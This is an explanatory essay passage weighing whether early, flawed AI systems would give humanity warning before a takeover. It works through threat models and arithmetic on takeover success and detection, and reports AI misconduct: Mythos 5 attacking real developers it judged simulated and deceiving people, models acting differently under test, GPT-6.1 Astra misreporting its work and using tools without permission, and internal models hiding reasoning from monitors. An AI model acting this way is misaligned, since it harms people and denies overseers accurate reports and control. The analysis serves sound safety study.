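A model might hold back when it thinks somebody is watching, but believing that it is in a test can also make it behave worse, possibly because it thinks nobody real will get hurt. Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack them. Anthropic reports that when it replayed its own four incidents, newer models caused harm less often, and only after describing the setting as simulated.

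For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat an attack as important evidence even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated. The developers Mythos 5 targeted in July were real, whatever the model had concluded about them.

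## What the record implies for the first very capable AI systems

Mythos 5's attack on a real software project failed because a maintainer rejected its code and AISI's staff noticed the traffic. Some people would find this reassuring, since an AI that attempts harm before it is capable enough to succeed gives people a warning. Others doubt that people would act on such warnings, or that every attempt would fail.

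### Too buggy to win

The hopeful view has a detailed defence from titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym and expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a buggy mess. An AGI is a system that can do nearly everything a person can. titotal's argument, set out in *The bullseye framework* (2023) and in exchanges with readers, has five premises:

1. All human beings have mental flaws and all complex programs have bugs, so AGI will probably have flaws too.
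2. Developers weed out the flaws that affect the work a system is built for, and leave the rest. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, which did his chess no harm.
3. Nobody can rehearse taking over the world, and any plan for it will include steps that an AI can get right only by trial and error.
4. An AI needs far less ability to escape and attack people than to subjugate them, so many AIs will be able to try before any can win.
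5. Some will try early, because an AI that waits may lose out to a stronger one with different goals. Their failures, or "warning shots", will lead people to strengthen their defences and do more safety research.

titotal accepts that many people could die along the way, and claims only that humanity would probably survive.

The evidence for the first premise is very strong. The UK's flight-planning software still contained a latent fault after processing 15 million plans. The second premise fits what engineers know about reliability growth, since developers mostly fix faults that cause failures they notice. KataGo became superhuman at Go without learning to defend against a trick that a novice can handle.

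But the second premise protects people only if developers leave out the skills that a takeover would need. titotal imagined a paperclip-making AI whose grasp of geopolitics nobody would bother to debug. A reader named Erich replied that people will want AI to plan strategy, run large organisations, do cybersecurity work and influence other people. Erich argued that running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of humanity than chess has with judging conspiracy theories. Researchers have since tested agents on several of these skills. Andon Labs had them run simulated businesses, and AISI's July test had them try to break into a network.

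titotal agreed with another reader that an AI trained in a huge number of fields would be far more dangerous than a specialist, but expected it to have gaps too. However many manuals on backflips it had read, it would not land one on its first try in a robot body.

### Do skills improve together?

Erich also expected general-purpose AI to improve at most tasks at once, as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Another commenter answered that intelligent people tend to do better at most things too, yet nobody is among the best at everything. Similarly, titotal argues that triathletes would lose a relay race to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. On this view, the strongest AI systems will be teams of specialists under a manager that may not be very clever, and people could replace the manager if it rebelled.

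Progress since then mostly supports Erich. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) describes rapid advances by the companies' internal models in maths, science, cybersecurity and AI research. A mathematician at Anthropic used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also rose very quickly. A general agent can also match a specialist program's skill by running that program, as some agents did when they used Stockfish in a chess tournament.

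These results don't show that an AI could run a secret conspiracy. A proof can be checked line by line and a game gives feedback after every move, so a model can find its mistakes quickly. titotal points out that an AI would have no training data for a worldwide conspiracy, which would depend on many unpredictable people.

But an AI may not need to be good at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* makes this case with Stockfish, which beats every human at chess but misjudges some positions that beginners understand. An opponent can exploit flaws like these only by finding them and steering the game towards them. People played against KataGo for years before researchers found its weakness, and the search took a lot of computing power. Humanity might not have that much time to study an AI that was attacking it.

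### Mistakes that nobody notices

titotal supports the third premise with an example from physics. Solving the Schrödinger equation exactly for even a few atoms would take more computer memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and check them by experiment. A very intelligent AI would have to do the same. Its experiments would take time, some would fail, and people might discover them.

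How much this helps depends on whether people notice. Suppose that a plan has 20 untested steps and that each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time. After a mistake, the AI can try again unless somebody has noticed, in which case the plan is over. If people notice a share d of the mistakes, the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

(0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1d))²⁰

If the AI's mistake rate stays the same, the plan succeeds 12% of the time when people notice every mistake, 34% when they notice half, and 90% when they notice only one in twenty.

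This is a serious problem for titotal's argument, because many failures in the record were silent, and Anthropic took months to discover a break-in by one of its models. An attempt to take over the world would probably be easier to notice than a misplaced backup, but its early steps might look like ordinary hacking or fraud.

### The gap between trying and succeeding

Some readers doubted that the two thresholds in the fourth premise are far apart. One said that the first version of an AGI might well be buggy, but developers would keep improving it, and any version good enough to be useful would already be a threat. Another pointed out that Go programs went from beating some good players to beating everyone within months. titotal answered that such fast improvement happens when a program can practise against itself at machine speed. Self-driving cars took far longer because they must handle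 freak events in the real world, and titotal expects a takeover to be more like driving than like Go.

If task length is a fair guide, the recent growth in METR's time horizons suggests a gap of a few years at most between AI systems that could attempt a takeover and ones that could succeed. Suppose success would require an AI to handle projects 100 times as long as those needed for a first attempt. That is about 6.6 doublings, which would take two years at the current pace of one every 3.6 months. If success also required 99% reliability, while an attempt required only 50%, the gap would be nearly two years longer. Nobody knows whether 100 is the right number, and AI systems may not improve at running a secret campaign against human opponents as fast as they improve at software tasks.

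titotal illustrates the gap with a story in which each AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over the world. Almost every hostile AI would then fail and serve as a warning. But with a billion separately designed AIs, the chance that at least one could succeed would be 63%, or 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹). A billion copies of one model would be much closer to a single draw, so either hardly any could succeed or nearly all of them could.

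### Would a flawed AI wait?

Several readers objected that an AI that knew which tasks it was bad at might avoid plans that depended on them and wait until it was stronger. titotal replied that no plan could avoid every untested step, and that waiting is also risky because other AIs will keep getting stronger.

Today's agents have limited ability to recognise their own weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues found them still poor at telling which of their attempts at open-ended tasks had worked, and KataGo often predicted a win until just before its position collapsed. Such systems could easily attack too early, as titotal expects. They could also fail erratically, since Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent over long tasks. However, if newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's recreated test because they recognised that it was a test, that would be a simple form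 of waiting to attack.

One commenter doubted that early rebellions would matter much, arguing that a weak AI would rebel early only if it expected a stronger one soon. If the stronger AI was also hostile, the warning would come too late to help, and if it was friendly, people would have been safe anyway. Replying to a similar objection, titotal argued that early attacks can change the outcome. If an AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, governments would respond with regulation, monitoring and research. Later AIs would be more capable, but the difficulty of taking over might have grown faster than their capabilities.

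### Failures with no second try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to kill everyone. After that, a single serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They say developers must therefore rely on safety methods tested only on weaker systems, and they expect those methods to fail under the new conditions. They compare the problem with space probes, which engineers cannot bring back for repair; nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run away faster than operators can respond; and computer security, where attackers look for the one unusual input that the designers missed.

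The record supports doubts about whether testing can show that a more capable AI is safe. Ariane 5's guidance software had worked on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5's first flight, under new conditions. The 3/n rule, which says that n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, assumes that the tests resemble real use. So a million safe runs by an AI that couldn't have done serious harm put no limit on how often a more capable one will choose to do it.

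The analogies themselves are weaker evidence because, like investigated accidents, they come from fields known for spectacular failures. Many first attempts work. Viking 1, the first American spacecraft to attempt a Mars landing, succeeded in 1976. Its engineers understood the physics and could test the parts on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody understands a trained model that well, and OpenAI's goblin episode supports their point, since staff explained the habit only after it had spread.

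The record doesn't establish that a very capable AI's first serious failure would also be the last. Humanity survived every failure in it, but the record could not include one that nobody survived. titotal and the two authors could both be right, with many recoverable failures followed by one that isn't. It would then matter how much people learn from the early failures. Suppose that each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of an irrecoverable failure. Over ten generations, the total risk is about 18%. If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk for the next, the total is about 4%.

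### More failures, and worse ones

In 2016 and again in 2018, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy forecast that AI failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious. He compared the failures of narrow systems to ordinary cybersecurity breaches, which people recover from, but thought people might not recover from even one failure of a superintelligent system.

Reported failures have become more serious. In 2025 the best-known agent accident was a deleted database that its owner restored, and a year later an agent was attacking strangers. But the forecast could come true just because people use AI more, even if no system becomes more dangerous. The worst failure also tends to be more damaging when there are more failures. If failures ten times as damaging are ten times as rare, a tenfold rise in the number of failures will typically make the worst one of the year ten times as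 damaging.

Titotal and Yudkowsky both expect more and worse failures, so Yampolskiy's forecast does little to settle their argument. Some systems have also become safer per unit of exposure, as Waymo's injury record shows.

### Many systems failing at once

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a different kind of disaster in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems that score well. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well because good behaviour keeps them in use. People notice and fix small failures, so reliance keeps growing until society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack creates conditions that were absent from the systems' training. A few systems fail, which makes conditions even more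 unusual and causes more to fail. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure".

He also saw a problem with relying on warnings. If people are good at stopping small failures early, there may never be a medium-sized one alarming enough to change policy.

The evidence that AI systems fail together is much stronger than the evidence that they seek influence. Copies of a model share every fault, and even different models share many errors. The San Francisco blackout that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff was a small version of Christiano's shock. Failures can also spread, as they did between Azure's storage servers. If each failed system causes an average of R others to fail, one initial failure leads to a total of

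1 ÷ (1 − R)

failures, as long as R is below 1. That is two failures when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the failures can continue until there are few systems left to fail. R can rise gradually as firms connect more of their systems, so a long run of small, contained outages doesn't show that the next one will be contained.

People have usually recovered from such failures within days, as they did after the CrowdStrike crashes. Recovery would be harder if the systems had goals of their own and resisted repair, but studies of agents have so far found little evidence of that. Mythos 5 did deceive people, but it did so to finish a task it had been given.

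A simpler obstacle is that people may no longer be able to do the work themselves. When the UK's flight-planning system failed, staff entering plans by hand could process them at only 7.5% of the system's busy-hour rate, even though they still knew how to do the job. A firm that has replaced its clerks with AI agents might get through even less of its normal workload by hand.

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. METR's reviewers have found agents gaming tests in this way, but counting past failures cannot confirm a forecast about the next three years.

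### Whether unreliability slows adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who documented leakage in published research, expect unreliability to slow the adoption of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, because putting a technology to use takes much longer than inventing it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, firms face regulators, lawsuits and lost customers, so an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone let it make important decisions. This would give people years to strengthen computer systems and institutions against an AI that misbehaved.

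Driverless cars fit this account well. Waymo expanded city by city inside geofences, and Cruise lost its permits within weeks of one badly handled crash. Agents' reliability lags behind their capability, which also gives cautious firms a reason to wait.

The sepsis model fits this argument less well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the model as an example of how hard it is to make AI work in high-stakes settings, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers exposed its weaknesses, and many kept the original version for years afterwards. Caution slows the adoption of systems whose failures people can see, but it may do little to slow the adoption of systems whose failures go unnoticed. Replit's agent and the one at PocketOS could both delete live data, and nobody had first tested whether they could be trusted with it.

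The time for hardening helps only if people use it to fix flaws. Anthropic publishes a list of software flaws that AI has found and reported. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of them. Many of these reports are probably recent, so that share should rise, but AI will also keep finding new flaws.

### Where the arguments part

These people mostly agree that the first very capable AI systems will have faults. They differ on what happens next:

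| | Does skill carry over to untested tasks? | Do people notice failures in time? | Do warnings change conduct? | Does deployment wait for reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| titotal | Poorly | Yes, because early attacks fail openly | Yes, a great deal | The argument does not depend on it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Well enough to be fatal | Not before the one that matters | Too little | No |
| Christiano (2019) | Not after a large shock | Small failures, yes | Perhaps only after a clear disaster | No, reliance keeps growing |
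| Narayanan and Kapoor | Only with experience in real use | Mostly | Yes | Yes, where mistakes are costly |

The older evidence is mixed on whether warnings change what companies do. After its July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its files in stages. Knight Capital repaired only the system behind its first trading accident, and a different system caused a far larger loss ten months later. Companies tend to fix the fault they have just seen, but titotal's argument depends on them preparing for attacks that haven't happened yet.

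### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what it found in its own tests (Maxwell Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to release it within days or weeks. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more willing to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

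OpenAI's decision to scrap the release came after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. Earlier in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision is therefore reasonable evidence that warnings can change what a company does, even when that means giving up a product and nobody has died. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since OpenAI held back a more capable model for being too unreliable.

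The pause was short, though. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra that month and two smaller models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It told the Journal that it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That model tended to leave obstacles out of its reports, so OpenAI had not fully solved the honesty problem that was part of the reason it cancelled GPT-6.1.

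A company can shelve only the models whose faults it finds. Suppose that one new model in five is unsafe, and that tests catch 80% of the unsafe ones and raise no false alarms. About one in 21 of the models it releases would then be unsafe. If models get better at hiding misbehaviour and the tests catch only 40%, that rises to about one in eight. The company would also shelve half as many models, which could look like an improvement in safety.

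### Models that stay inside the company

Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

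The sources were anonymous, and Mills gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model misbehaved in one test in ten or one in ten thousand. Alarmed people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen failures that are not in any public database, and the GPT-6.1 decision shows that at least some of the problems are real.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are prepared to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could delay releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Some employees fear executives will put profits first anyway.

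The companies are also debating whether to keep their most powerful models for internal use. That would reduce the risk of Christiano's disaster, at least for a while, because fewer businesses would depend on the same model. But Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and doing so would weaken the safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A developer can use a new model the day it finishes training, without convincing a hospital or a regulator that it is reliable, and may give it access to the company's own code.

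Internal models have already caused harm outside the companies that built them. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. An internal model also has far fewer users to notice its mistakes. In 2025, customers complained about Claude's degraded answers weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation.
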